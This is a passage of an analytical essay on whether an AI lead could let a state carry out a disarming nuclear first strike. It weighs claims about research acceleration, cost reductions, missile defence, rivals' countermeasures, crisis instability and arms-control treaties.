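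Most academic theorists and the American government disagree about whether a first strike must destroy a rival's whole arsenal to be useful. Most theorists think that destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be useless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. The government has long tried to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war, because it sees losing two cities as very different from losing 20. It also hopes that being able to limit damage makes its threats more believable. If the government is right, AI could have some strategic value long before a complete first strike was possible, because each improvement would reduce the expected damage. However, how much damage a country will accept is a political question that a rival's leaders cannot settle with an AI model.

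### Could automated research compound?

The best argument that AI could overturn deterrence is that a state with a large AI lead would automate much of its military research, which would give it better sensors and cheaper missiles. Its existing factories, test ranges and arsenal would let it turn this research into working systems sooner than anyone else could. Its AI would also speed up AI research, so its lead would grow. If all of this is right, existing weapons capacity would make a model far more valuable. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could try to overturn deterrence this way.

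*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the class's service life. According to the paper, governments have no experience of "a century of military science occurring every decade".

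This is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues avoid forecasting dates. They report that very few measurements have been made so far of how much AI speeds up science. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, which is also a tenfold acceleration. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from flawed theories, which researchers would then keep for longer. Jason Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper on AI and security, so the two papers are not independent support for rapid acceleration.

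Even if AI delivered a century's worth of scientific progress, states would still have to build the equipment to use it. A state that learned in 2035 how to detect submarines across the oceans, for example, would still have to manufacture and deploy the sensors. Pimpale himself accepts that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments, as Amdahl's law implies.

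His case therefore depends heavily on cost. He argues that a successful first strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive, and expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He cites as evidence the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making their products and providing their services.

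These figures do not support a tenfold reduction on their own. If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of what they spend now, so their costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the cost of production by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that production includes a lot of office work, and that the price of components partly reflects the cost of researching and testing them. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he says the gap is partly due to companies making so few of them. A state that ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread the cost of research over all of them even without AI, so AI would save less on each.

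The savings matter because of what strategists call the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. He supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, which reverses the ratio. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the prices equal, although his longer article speaks of costs falling by "orders of magnitude". The comparison is worse for interceptors in space. If each extra missile requires 1,600 more of them, they cost $160 million even at $100,000 each. Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, so the true disadvantage would be smaller, but the state with the missiles could still add them in one place and force its rival to add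 interceptors all round the world.

Orbital missile defences would also be hard to build quickly enough. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to strike without suffering serious retaliation. To put 100,000 interceptors in orbit in five years, it would have to launch about 55 a day. SpaceX took more than six years to launch its first 10,000 Starlink satellites. If each interceptor lasted five years, the state would have to keep launching at that rate to replace them. Automated factories might eventually make this possible, but other states would see it happening.

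Advances that need less construction are harder for rivals to detect. If a new model suddenly made much better use of satellite images that the United States already collects, China might not know. As Winter-Levy says, this could create a more dangerous period than a new network of ocean sensors, which rivals would notice. But the breakthrough would mainly help locate mobile launchers, and the attacker would still have to deal with submarines.

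### Countermeasures, and what a frightened rival might do

A state that anticipates the threat can do much to strengthen its deterrent within two to five years. China built around 300 missile silos in about three years in the early 2020s, long before automated factories. A state can also put more submarines to sea, and Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. They think constant innovation could probably preserve a threat of unacceptable retaliation, though at the risk of an arms race. Pimpale objects that a defender without comparable AI would spend more on each new weapon than the attacker would spend to defeat it, and would adapt more slowly.

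The result would probably differ from one rival to another. The forum post concludes that the United States would probably fail to disarm China, which has fewer warheads than Russia but has its own AI industry that could design countermeasures. Russia's huge arsenal would keep it safe at first, but its power might decline as economies with advanced AI outgrew it. The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. This seems plausible, and it suggests that AI would be most valuable against the rivals that already worry the United States least as military competitors. Those rivals might also find a protector.

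Fear of a disarming first strike could be dangerous even if such a strike never became possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states that expect rivals to be able to find their weapons will move towards hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous warnings seriously. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. An officer who believed that American AI could destroy his country's arsenal in ten minutes might have been less willing to dismiss the warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the states least sure of their second-strike capability will be the most likely to use AI dangerously in their own nuclear forces.

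Goldstein and Salib describe even more desperate measures. A state might give more officers the authority to launch, build its own version of Dead Hand, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. No missile defence could stop that last threat. These measures would all make deterrence harder to break and accidental nuclear war more likely.

The formula for a first strike assumes that a state that waits is safe. Without that assumption, it shows how one side's fear can make the other more dangerous. Suppose that in a crisis the stronger state thinks its nervous rival has a 20 per cent chance of launching by mistake or in panic. The stronger state's expected loss from waiting is then 0.2D. If its own first strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, its expected loss from attacking is only 0.1D, so attacking looks better even though the state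 has nothing to gain from it. The same is true whenever the rival seems more likely to launch than the first strike is to fail. A state with a large AI lead could therefore come under pressure to start a war that neither side wants.

The weaker state might also attack before the gap became too large, probably by sabotaging data centres or chip supplies rather than by using nuclear weapons. Pruet and colleagues think that a state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but has a much stronger reason to act early if they arrive suddenly and promise a decisive advantage. Claims that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world can create this danger even if they are false, so Lalwani advises governments to be careful about making them.

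A treaty could limit satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign, on the grounds that only the weaker side would gain. But the leader would gain too if the treaty made its rival less frightened and so less likely to launch by mistake. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, accepting that each would be able to destroy the other.
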